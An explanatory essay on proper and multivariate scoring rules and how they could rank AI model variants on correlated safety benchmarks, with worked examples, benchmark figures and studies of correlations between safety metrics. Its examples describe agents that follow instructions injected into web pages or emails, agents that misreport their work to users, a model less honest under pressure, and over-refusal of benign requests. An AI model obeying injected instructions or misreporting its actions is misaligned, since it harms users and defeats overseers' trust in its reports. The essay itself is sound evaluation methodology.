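# Multivariate scoring rules for comparing AI models on correlated safety benchmarks

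## Safety metrics, probability forecasts and scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a probability forecast against the actual outcome. Meteorologists developed such rules to check weather forecasts, and economists and psychologists later adopted them. A rule is proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting probabilities other than the ones they believe. Multivariate scoring rules evaluate forecasts of several quantities, including how those quantities vary together. In principle, they could help a developer choose among versions of an AI model tested on several safety benchmarks with correlated results. No published study appears to have used them this way, although the underlying statistics are old and well understood.

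Training an AI model produces many candidates, or variants: checkpoints saved along the way, fine-tuned versions, finished releases. The developer tests each one on whether it refuses harmful requests, whether it also refuses harmless ones (over-refusal), whether it tells the truth, and whether it resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Then someone has to put the variants in one order, and the four results may not agree. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards, contains a good example. These are its figures for five Claude models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation:

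| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 beat Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in both columns, so on these figures neither Sonnet 5 nor Opus 5 can rank first. The remaining three can't be ranked from the table alone. Fable 5.1 is the worst of the five models in the first column and the best in the second. The other two kinds of test don't settle the order either. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, but as its most robust model to date on an external prompt injection benchmark. The order also depends on the setting. With the claude.ai website's system prompt, Fable 5.1 gives harmless responses 99.53%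 of the time, almost the same as Fable 5's 99.54%, and still has the lowest over-refusal rate.

### What a safety benchmark produces

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a procedure for grading the responses. Each test case, usually a prompt or a task, is called an item. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), an audit of four language models, used two benchmarks. SORRY-Bench has 450 clearly harmful prompts in 45 categories, and OR-Bench has prompts that look toxic but are benign. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes a case of over-refusal in which Llama-3-8B, a small open model, refused a user who wanted guidance on building a website for debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech.

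A safety metric is the number or yes/no result that a benchmark assigns to a model's behaviour. It can describe one response ("complied with the harmful request") or a set of responses (the compliance rate). Developers often run each item several times because the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. In a test of Claude as a coding agent, Anthropic (2026) ran 61 policy-violating requests ten times each. The small Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the time, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the time. Opus did better on a separate prompt injection benchmark, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time, compared with 7.1% for Haiku.

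The judge, which can be a person, a set of rules or another language model, decides whether a response counts as a failure, and the results depend a good deal on its standard. Most of Fable 5.1's gap to Opus 5 in the table came from questions about illegal substances, where Fable 5.1 tended to decline the explicit request but then give related practical details. Anthropic graded conservatively and flagged many of these responses even though they discouraged drug use. Automated judges can also fail to reach a verdict. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that they labelled a significant fraction of small models' responses "ambiguous", which made the resulting rankings hard to interpret.

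The results on all safety metrics for one unit of evaluation form an outcome vector. The unit can be a prompt, a task, a single run or a whole model. Each row of the table is a two-entry outcome vector for a whole model. For a single run of an agent (a model that acts through software tools), the vector might be (1, 0), meaning that the agent followed an injected instruction but did not misreport its actions to the user.

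### Scoring rules and the reward for honesty

A probability forecast states, before the test, how probable each result is. The forecast P is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, and y is the outcome that occurs. A scoring rule S assigns the pair a number S(P, y), where lower is better. This number rates the forecast, not the model whose behaviour the forecast describes.

If outcomes really follow a distribution Q, then the forecast P has an expected score, its long-run average, which statisticians write S(P, Q). The rule is proper if

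S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, motivate the condition with a forecaster who has to pay S as a penalty. If she believes Q, she will announce whatever P makes her expected penalty smallest, and the designer of the rule wants that P to be Q itself.

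The standard example comes from the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters were "hedging", or predicting something other than what they expected because the verification system gave them a better score for it. He proposed a score that removes this incentive. The modern form of the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

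Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.3. If she reports p, her expected score is

0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.3)².

The squared term on the right is zero at p = 0.3 and positive everywhere else, so she gets her lowest expected score, 0.21, by reporting honestly. Reporting 0.5 would give 0.25, and reporting 0 would give 0.30. Brier illustrated the point with ten actual forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42 on his original scale, which is double the modern figure because it counts the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately. A constant 0.2 would have scored 0.44. The actual forecasts, which varied from case to case, scored 0.19.

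Propriety depends on the squaring. Under absolute error, |p − y|, the same forecaster expects an error of 0.3 × (1 − p) + 0.7 × p = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is smallest at p = 0. Her expected error is 0.30 if she declares rain impossible and 0.42 if she reports her actual belief of 0.3. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that for any belief other than exactly one half, a forecaster minimizes her expected absolute error by rounding that belief to 0 or 1. This would be a bad property in safety testing, where the failures of interest are often rare. Someone who believes that a variant fails a test 10% of the time expects an absolute error of 0.18 for saying so and 0.10 for saying that it never fails.

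A proper scoring rule guarantees that the true distribution scores best in the long run, but it does not fix the order of forecasts that are all somewhat wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank such forecasts differently even with infinite data, so the choice of rule needs a justification. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, stress that scoring rules are for comparing forecasts, and that checking whether a forecast fits the observations takes other tools. The forecasts being compared must also cover the same cases, because some situations are easier to predict than others, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note about weather in different places and seasons in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

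### From yes/no events to quantities

Not every safety metric is yes or no. A judge might rate the severity of a harmful response from 0 to 10, or the metric might be a failure rate. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which the statistical literature traces to Matheson and Winkler in 1976, carries the Brier score over to such quantities. Pick a threshold, say 3. Whether the outcome lands at or below 3 is a yes/no event, the forecast implies a probability for it, and the Brier score applies. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every possible threshold:

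CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is no larger than x, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the actual outcome is no larger than x and 0 otherwise. When the forecast has a finite mean, the same score has a second form that is easier to work with:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where E stands for an average and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. Suppose the forecast puts half its probability on severity 2 and half on severity 6, and the outcome is 3. Draws from the forecast miss the outcome by 1 or by 3, which averages 2. Two independent draws differ by 4 half of the time and by 0 the other half, which also averages 2. The score is 2 − 1 = 1. A bare prediction of "4" would score 1 as well, since for a forecast of a single value the CRPS is just the absolute error.

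The CRPS is strictly proper even though its first term, absolute error, is improper on its own. Its second term reduces the penalty for uncertain forecasts by exactly the amount needed to make honest forecasts score best on average. For a yes/no event, the first term is |p − y| and the second is p(1 − p), which is largest when the forecast is most uncertain. Subtracting the second from the first gives (p − y)², again the Brier score.

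Gneiting and Raftery published the journal version of their paper in 2007, and it became the standard reference. It characterises the proper scoring rules for outcomes of almost any kind, where McCarthy in 1956 had covered only finite sets of outcomes. It also introduces the energy score, which replaces the distance between two numbers in the second form of the CRPS with the distance between two vectors. (They count higher scores as better, so their formulas carry the opposite sign.)

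### What separate scores leave out

A developer could avoid vectors by scoring the forecast for each metric separately and adding up the results, but the total would not measure how well the forecast captures dependence between the metrics. In an invented example, two yes/no metrics record whether an agent followed an injected instruction during a run and whether it misreported its work to the user. Each failure occurs in 10% of runs, and both occur in 5%.

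The 10% figures give the marginal distributions, which describe each metric alone. The 5% figure reflects dependence, which is how the metrics vary together beyond what the marginals imply. If the failures were independent, they would coincide in 10% × 10% = 1% of runs. A joint forecast assigns a probability to each of the four combinations of outcomes. Forecast A below is the true distribution, and forecast B has the same marginals but assumes independence.

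| Outcome of one run | Forecast A | Forecast B | Sum of the two Brier scores, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both failures | 5% | 1% | 1.62 |
| Injection failure only | 5% | 9% | 0.82 |
| Misreporting only | 5% | 9% | 0.82 |
| No failure | 85% | 81% | 0.02 |

The last column needs only one set of numbers because A and B always receive the same Brier scores. Each score depends on the forecast only through its 10% marginal, which is the same for A and B. The sum of the scores therefore does not reflect how their joint predictions differ. Over 10,000 runs, A predicts 500 double failures and B predicts 100. A predicts at least one failure in 15% of runs, and B predicts at least one in 19%.

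Gneiting and Raftery observe that a sum of proper scores is also proper. For joint forecasts, however, the summed score is not strictly proper. B has the same expected score as the true distribution, 0.18, so further testing with this score cannot distinguish them. Only a rule that scores the joint forecast as a whole can.

### Calibration, sharpness and exchangeability

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them. Brier ran this check on 85 rain forecasts and concluded that the forecaster needed to adjust the probability scale. Calibration also applies to whole outcome vectors. Forecast B in the example is calibrated for each metric separately, but double failures happen five times as often as it implies.

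Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, and it does not depend on the outcome. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible subject to being calibrated. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but gives little help in deciding when to take an umbrella. Another who says 80% on a third of the days and 5% on the rest is equally calibrated and much sharper, provided it rains at those rates. Proper scores reflect this difference. For example, the first forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.21 and the second's is 0.085, where lower is better.

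Observations are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint probability. When someone draws balls from a bag without looking, red then blue is as likely as blue then red, even if they don't put the balls back and each draw changes the odds for the next. Daily temperatures from January to June are not exchangeable, because shuffling them would destroy the warming trend. A developer who averages scores over tested prompts usually wants the average to hold for untested prompts too, and that inference is easiest to defend when the tested and untested prompts are exchangeable.

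## What a scoring rule grades when the candidates are AI models

A scoring rule grades a forecast against an outcome, but safety benchmarks produce only outcomes. For example, Anthropic's 0% over-refusal figure for Fable 5.1 records what the model did on a set of test prompts and involves no forecast. Before a developer can rank variants with a scoring rule, someone has to choose what to treat as the forecast, and that choice determines what the ranking measures.

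### Why "perfectly safe" can't play the part of the outcome

A developer can use a scoring rule without a forecaster by treating each variant's distribution of results as the forecast and a perfect result (zero harm on every metric) as the outcome. The rule then measures how far apart the two are. This method correctly ranks a variant that never does harm first, with a score of zero, but it runs into problems with variants that do some harm, which in practice means all of them.

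Suppose a judge rates harm on a scale that starts at 0. Variant A always causes harm of 1. Variant B causes harm of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so the average harm is 1 for both. For a single metric the energy score is the CRPS. With "zero harm" as the outcome, its two terms and their difference are:

| | Average distance from zero harm | Half the average distance between two draws | Score (lower is better) |
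|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Variant B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B scores twice as well as A but is no safer on average. The second term keeps the CRPS fair to honest forecasters, but when there is no forecaster it rewards erratic behaviour. The reward is large enough that a variant causing harm of 0 or 3 with equal chance scores 0.75 and beats A, despite doing 50% more harm on average. The variant's score matches A's only when the larger harm reaches 4, and the variant then does twice as much harm as A on average.

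With several metrics, the way the rule measures distance also determines trade-offs that the developer should decide. Suppose two variants of the agent from the earlier example have the same 10% failure rates, but the two failures coincide in 5% of runs for the first variant and 1% for the second. Measured against a perfect result, the energy score is 0.017 for the first and 0.024 for the second, where lower is better. The first variant scores better because the straight-line distance from no failures to two failures is only 1.41, while two single failures add up to 2. A developer might agree with that order because the first variant has fewer runs with any failure (15% against 19%), but a developer who is especially worried about an agent that obeys an attacker and then hides it would disagree.

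The Mahalanobis distance looks better suited to correlated metrics, because it adjusts for how much each metric varies and how the metrics move together. For two metrics with variance 1 and correlation ρ, a variant that misses the ideal by x on one and y on the other has a squared distance of

(x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose the correlation between the two metrics, estimated from earlier models, is 0.9. A variant that is one unit off on both metrics has a squared distance from the ideal of 0.2/0.19, or 1.05. A variant that is one unit off on only one metric has a squared distance of 1/0.19, or 5.26. The second variant is at least as good on both metrics, yet its squared distance is five times as large. The first would have to be 2.24 units off on both metrics to be equally far from the ideal. This happens because the distance measures how unusual a result is, and when metrics are this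 strongly correlated, missing on both is common and missing on only one is rare.

Unusualness is sometimes the right thing to measure. Climate scientists use the same distance in the "optimal fingerprint" method to test whether a warming signal stands out from natural variability. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, show that the squared distance is proper as long as the variances and correlations don't come from the forecast being graded. So the reversal above happens even with a proper measure. If the variances do come from the forecast, the squared distance is also improper, because a forecaster can shrink it by inflating them. For a variant graded by its own variances, doubling the standard deviation of every metric would cut its squared distance from the ideal to a quarter.

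### Four arrangements that make sense

There are at least four ways to use scoring rules with AI models without making this mistake. They serve different purposes, and only the last is a method for choosing the safest variant.

| Arrangement | Forecast | Outcome | What a low score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidates issue probabilities | Each candidate's stated probability, for example that a prompt is harmful | The correct label, or what then happened | The candidate is a good forecaster |
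| Rival predictors of one model | Each predictor's probability that the model will fail a given item | The model's result on that item | The predictor is good; the model gets no rank |
| Comparison with a reference | The variant's distribution of results | The reference's distribution of results | The variant resembles the reference |
| Forecast first, then choose | A joint forecast of each variant's results | The variant's actual results | The forecasts deserve trust; a separate loss function ranks the variants |

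### When the candidates issue probabilities

Some AI models are built to make forecasts. A guard model, for example, estimates the probability that a prompt or response is harmful, so that a product can block it. The developer can apply a scoring rule directly to these estimates, with human labels as the outcomes. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) does this for several guard models, averaging over seven benchmarks that the models had not trained on. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, has the best Brier score, 0.085, followed by Llama-Guard 3 at 0.098.

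The order further down the ranking depends on the rule. Llama-Guard 4 has a better Brier score than the largest ShieldGemma model, 0.127 against 0.166, but a far worse logarithmic score, 1.69 against 0.51. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Both rules are proper, but the Brier score for a yes/no event never exceeds 1, while a classifier that is 99.9% sure and wrong gets a logarithmic score of 6.9, so a few confident mistakes can make its average much worse. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict values in tables, likewise found that rankings depended on the rule.

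A guard model can score well and still make the kind of mistake that matters most to its owner. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares language models as content moderators, partly by expected calibration error, which groups forecasts by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the observed frequency. Of the ranked models, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error and the lowest logarithmic score, but it also missed more harmful items than any other. Llama-3.1-8B instead flagged too much. Its calibration error was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, so its overall figure depended heavily on the benchmark's mix of the two.

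Models can also forecast their own behaviour. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, phrased in several ways, and then gave them the same requests in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behaviour correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. Llama erred mainly by predicting refusals that it then did not make. These scores rank the models by self-knowledge, so a model that correctly predicted it would comply with every harmful request would get a perfect score. The ranking also depends on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, below Llama's 79.7%.

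The most direct test of scoring rules on variants of a single model comes from general forecasting. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five variants of the open model GPT-OSS-120B to predict news events, such as whether a government would suspend a tariff by a given date. The variants differed only in the proper scoring rule used as the reward, which was the logarithmic, Brier or spherical score or one of two "beta" rules. Beta rules concentrate the penalty on a chosen part of the probability scale, and these two emphasised low probabilities (Beta(2,8)) and probabilities near one half (Beta(8,8)). For each of 7,076 training questions, the model read news from before a cutoff date and produced eight forecasts, and training made the forecasts that beat the group's average score more likely.

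They then tested all the variants on 965 new questions, with five forecasts per question. In the table, lower is better in every column, so the logarithmic scores have the opposite sign from the paper's.

| Rule used as reward | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.0568 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.0434 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.0449 |
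| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.0538 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.0954 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.1099 |

Training helped under every rule. Answering "28.5%" to every question, the share that turned out "yes", would give a Brier score of 0.204. The order among the trained variants is much less certain. The Brier-trained variant scored 0.0005 better than the log-trained one on the Brier score but did worse on the other two measures. When Turtel and colleagues retrained both with three random seeds each, the log-trained variant had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. The three Brier-trained versions ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a spread about nine times the original gap. With one forecast per question instead of five, the Beta(2,8) variant came first.

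The Brier-trained and log-trained forecasts still differed in the kind of error they made after the retraining. According to a statistical model that splits forecast error into three parts, the Brier-trained forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, and the log-trained ones had less bias and less random noise. This difference could help a developer choose a forecaster, but it does not indicate which variant is more likely to help build a weapon.

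### Rival predictors of one model

The forecasts can also come from separate predictors that estimate how likely a model is to fail on each item. The model's results then provide the outcomes, and a proper score shows which predictor is best. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for such predictors, which it calls assessors. An assessor sees a question but not the model's answer, and states the probability that the model will get it right. The baseline assessors were simple classifiers that used a numerical summary of the question's text. The researchers trained and tested 12 assessors for each of 41 language models (492 pairs) on separate parts of MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 exam questions.

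Most assessors did about as well as a constant forecast of the model's average accuracy. The best assessor got about 0.15 on a rescaled Brier score, where that constant forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The assessors did worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks they had not trained on.

Pacchiardi and colleagues warn against ranking models by how well assessors predict them, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable and would rank first. Likewise, a variant that complied with every harmful request would tie with one that refused them all. The ordinary Brier score has a related problem, since its scale depends on how often the model fails. A constant forecast at the true rate gets 0.25 for a model that fails half the time and about 0.01 for one that fails 1% of the time, although neither forecast distinguishes the items the model fails from those it passes.

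Their solution combines accuracy with predictability. They discard every question on which the assessor gives the model a probability of success below some threshold, raise the threshold until the model's error rate on the remaining questions falls within a tolerance, and report the share of questions left. In their illustration, one system is right 66% of the time and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132. A second system is right only 50% of the time, but its assessor has a Brier score of 0.029. The second system and its assessor do better together because a user can tell in advance which questions to trust the system with.

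Among the real pairs, the ranking changed with the tolerance. The share of usable questions fell steeply once the required accuracy reached 90%, and above 95% it was close to zero for every assessor. Safety work often requires much tighter tolerances than that.

PredictaBoard covers right and wrong answers, but suggests an extension to safety benchmarks. *ProbGuard* (2026) already applies a similar idea to harmful requests. Its guard model reads the first 5 to 20 tokens (word fragments) of another model's response and estimates the risk of an unsafe continuation. The researchers estimated the actual risk by sampling 16 continuations from each opening, then used the Brier score to compare it with the prediction. They needed repeated samples because the same opening can lead to a safe response in one run and an unsafe one in another.

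### Comparing variants with a reference

A developer may have no forecaster but plenty of results from a system that serves as a standard. The task is then to compare two distributions, and any proper score supplies a way to do it. The divergence of P from Q is

d(P, Q) = S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q),

the extra score that a forecaster expects to pay for announcing P when the truth is Q. For the CRPS this works out as the squared gap between the two cumulative distributions, added up over all thresholds. Statisticians call it the integrated quadratic distance or the Cramér distance.

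In practice, the reference distribution is known only from a limited number of observations, and some popular distances are then misleading. Suppose the reference system fails 25% of the time and the developer has seen ten of its runs. Simulations by Thorarinsdottir and colleagues imply that a variant that fails 10% of the time will, on average, have a smaller Hellinger distance from those ten runs than a variant that fails exactly 25% of the time. Another common measure, the area between the two cumulative distributions, can favor models with too little variation, and in one of their examples it does so even with 25 observations.

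Divergences built from proper scores avoid this at any sample size. The term S(Q, Q), computed from the sample, is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The remaining term is an ordinary average score, and because the score is proper, the true distribution has the lowest expected value.

A climate model can't predict the weather on a particular day decades ahead, so Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, for example, compared models with observations by distribution rather than day by day. For 15 climate models, they took the hottest temperature of each year from 1961 to 1990 in 154 grid boxes covering much of Europe, and measured the integrated quadratic distance from two reconstructions of the actual weather. The two reconstructions differed somewhat, which set a limit on how well any model could do, and three of the 15 models reached it. A safety team could find a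 similar limit by running the reference system twice and measuring the divergence between the two sets of results.

Later climate studies examined what determines these rankings. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024) splits the distance for each of 29 models into a part due to temperatures being too high or too low overall and a part due to their varying too much or too little. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) examines 30 newer models and finds that two proper divergences are biased in opposite directions. The pattern was the same for all 30 models: where temperatures varied too much, the Cramér distance improved when the researchers made them vary too little by the same factor, and where temperatures varied too little, the divergence based on the logarithmic score improved when the researchers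 made them vary too much.

For AI models, the larger difficulty is choosing the reference. Climate scientists want their models to resemble the real climate, but resembling a reference makes an AI model safe only if the reference is safe. A divergence measures how far a model is from the reference, not whether it is better or worse. Suppose the reference is last year's release, which fails a safety test 10% of the time, and two new variants fail 2% and 17% of the time. The Brier divergence is the squared difference in failure rates, 0.0064 for the first variant and 0.0049 for the second, so the more dangerous variant ranks higher. Choosing an imaginary reference that never does harm doesn't help, because the divergence from it is the energy score against a perfect result, which reduces a model's penalty when its behaviour is erratic.

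The comparison is more useful for detecting change. A developer who has compressed an approved model to make it cheaper to run wants the copy to behave like the original, so any large divergence is a reason to look closer. It helps to compare whole outcome vectors. Suppose both models fail each of two metrics in 10% of runs, but the original fails both metrics together in 5% of runs and the copy does so in 1%. The divergences for the separate metrics are then zero, while the Brier divergence over the four combinations of outcomes is 0.0064. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues make the same point about temperature, where comparing sites one at a time can't show whether a model gets simultaneous heatwaves at several sites right.

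### Forecasting first and choosing afterwards

In the remaining arrangement, a forecaster (a statistical model, a panel of experts or another AI model) produces a joint forecast for each variant. A scoring rule grades those forecasts against test results, and a loss function, which measures how bad each possible result would be, ranks the variants by expected loss.

Variants A and B from the start of this section show why the two jobs should stay separate. If the developer's loss equals the amount of harm, A and B both have an expected loss of 1, so neither is the better choice. If large harms are disproportionately bad, the loss might be the square of the harm. A's expected loss is then 1 and B's is 2, so A is the better choice. The energy score gave the opposite order when "perfectly safe" was used as the outcome.

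The forecaster's own scores don't rank the variants either. A forecaster who knows both variants perfectly will predict 1 for A, and 0 or 2 with equal chance for B. Her expected CRPS is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, because nobody can know whether B will produce 0 or 2 on a given run. Waghmare and Ziegel call this unavoidable part of the score the entropy of the distribution. It measures how unpredictable a variant is, so it would still be 0 if A caused harm of 10 every time.

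A multivariate rule is useful here because many plausible loss functions depend on combinations of failures. If an agent that both obeys an attacker and misreports its work is much worse than two agents that each do only one, the choice of variant depends on how often the failures coincide. The developer then needs to know whether the forecaster predicts that frequency accurately. All the AI studies above grade forecasts of one outcome at a time, so they offer little evidence on how well anyone can predict how often failures coincide.

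## How safety metrics correlate, and at what level

Four studies from 2026 report correlations between safety benchmarks, all calculated across models. A high correlation means that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on another. These correlations could be a starting point for a forecaster predicting how often an agent's failures coincide, but they don't show whether any single model's failures happen together.

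### Three levels of correlation

In an invented example, two variants of an agent complete the same number of runs, and a judge checks every run for two kinds of failure. The safer variant fails on each metric in 2% of runs and the riskier one in 20%. Within each variant the failures are independent, so both occur in 0.04% of the safer variant's runs and in 4% of the riskier one's. For two yes/no metrics with the same failure rate p, the correlation is

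(share of runs with both failures − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

which is zero for either variant. Someone who pools all the runs gets a failure rate of 11% on each metric and double failures in 2.02% of runs, and the formula then gives 0.0081/0.0979, or about 0.08. Someone who compares the two variants' failure rates instead gets a correlation of exactly 1, because the variant that is worse on one metric is also worse on the other.

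All three numbers are correct, but only the correlation of 0 helps predict what either variant will do. A forecaster who applied the correlation of 1 would predict double failures in 20% of the riskier variant's runs, five times the true rate, and in 2% of the safer variant's runs, fifty times the true rate. The correlations within and across variants can also have opposite signs. Suppose one variant obeys injected instructions in 5% of runs and misreports its work in 15%, another has these rates swapped, and each variant does both in 4% of its runs. The correlation is then 0.42 within each variant and −1 across the two.

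Repeated runs of the same task add another level at which metrics can correlate. In the earlier example, where each failure occurs in 10% of runs and both in 5%, the correlation is 0.44. Perhaps all tasks are alike, and the agent has a 5% chance of failing both ways on any of them. Or perhaps a fifth of the tasks are tricky, and the agent fails each metric independently half the time on those and never fails on the rest. Both explanations produce these rates, so a developer who runs each task once can't tell them apart. If tricky tasks are the cause, the developer can prevent every double failure by screening them out, and an agent that has just failed both ways will do so again on 25% of retries. If all tasks are alike, screening doesn't help, and the agent will fail both ways again on 5% of retries.

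| Level | What varies | What stays fixed | Forecasts that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across prompts or tasks | The task | The variant | How often one variant's failures will coincide in use |
| Across repeated runs | The randomness in the model's responses | The variant and the task | What will happen on a known task, or on a retry |
| Across models | The model | The benchmarks | A new variant's results on tests it hasn't taken yet |

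Developers can use correlations across models to predict, for example, a new checkpoint's over-refusal rate from its refusal rate before running the over-refusal test. They can't use these correlations to determine how often one variant's failures will coincide.

Measuring correlations at the within-variant levels requires a judge to grade the same run on several metrics, which most pairs of benchmarks don't allow. HarmBench consists of harmful requests and OR-Bench of harmless ones, so they share no prompts. AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark for agents, is an exception because it checks both whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent finished the user's task.

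There is even less evidence on repeated runs. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected one response per prompt for their main analysis. When they queried the same hosted models again, the median model's result changed on 2.8% of the items in Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, and on 25% of the items in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Some of the difference comes from the judges, since TruthfulQA's judge applies a cutoff to a similarity score, and small changes in wording can move the score across it. Each figure covers a single benchmark, so they don't show whether two metrics change together between runs.

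### Correlations across large groups of models

Early work on correlations across models focused on general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely follow a general capability score, so a developer can appear to improve safety just by building a more capable model. The 2026 studies also compare safety benchmarks with each other, and their results vary too much for a single capability score to explain.

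Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 chat models, from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in all. They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and sets the probability of a safe response at

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty responds safely half the time, and high discrimination means that this probability rises steeply with ability around that point. The researchers fitted this formula to each benchmark separately, giving each model eight abilities, and then correlated the abilities across the 134 models with a valid result on every item.

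Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which are both higher for models that refuse more harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, where a high score means little over-refusal, were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

The researchers then used factor analysis, which approximates a table of correlations using a few underlying quantities. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm. Some statistical criteria favored three factors and others two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only "at least two" as robust.

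The names are uncertain too, because the factors line up exactly with the way each benchmark grades responses:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | A language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A smaller trained scorer or classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for fixed strings of text |

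Five of these benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests: HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench. They are spread over all three factors, grouped by type of grader. With only eight benchmarks, this grouping could be a coincidence, and differences in the tests' content could also explain it. But a model that phrases its refusals unusually will do badly wherever the grader searches for stock phrases, and that alone could make AdvBench and Health-ORSC correlate.

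In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger collection of benchmarks. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, with four capability concepts, such as reasoning, and seven safety concepts, such as refusal and bias. They dropped eight benchmarks that couldn't rank models reliably and correlated the models' rankings on the other 48. Benchmarks for the same capability concept consistently ranked models similarly. Correlations among safety benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content varied widely and were often near or below zero.

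The researchers tested how well a shared concept and a shared format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension or refusal. The formats were multiple choice, free response scored by exact match, and free response scored by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they separated the benchmarks only by whether a language model scored them, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058. A multiple-choice test of refusal, for example, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the free-response tests of refusal. Its correlation with LSAT, a test of analytical reasoning from law school admission exams, was 0.50.

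Desai and colleagues also refine the earlier finding about capability. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, but the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. WMDP, one of the unsafe behaviour benchmarks, tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so a model that knows more looks less safe. When scored on accuracy, BBQ, a popular test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. Its questions describe an ambiguous situation, and the right answer is often that there isn't enough information to tell. Models can get these questions wrong because they are biased or because they reason badly.

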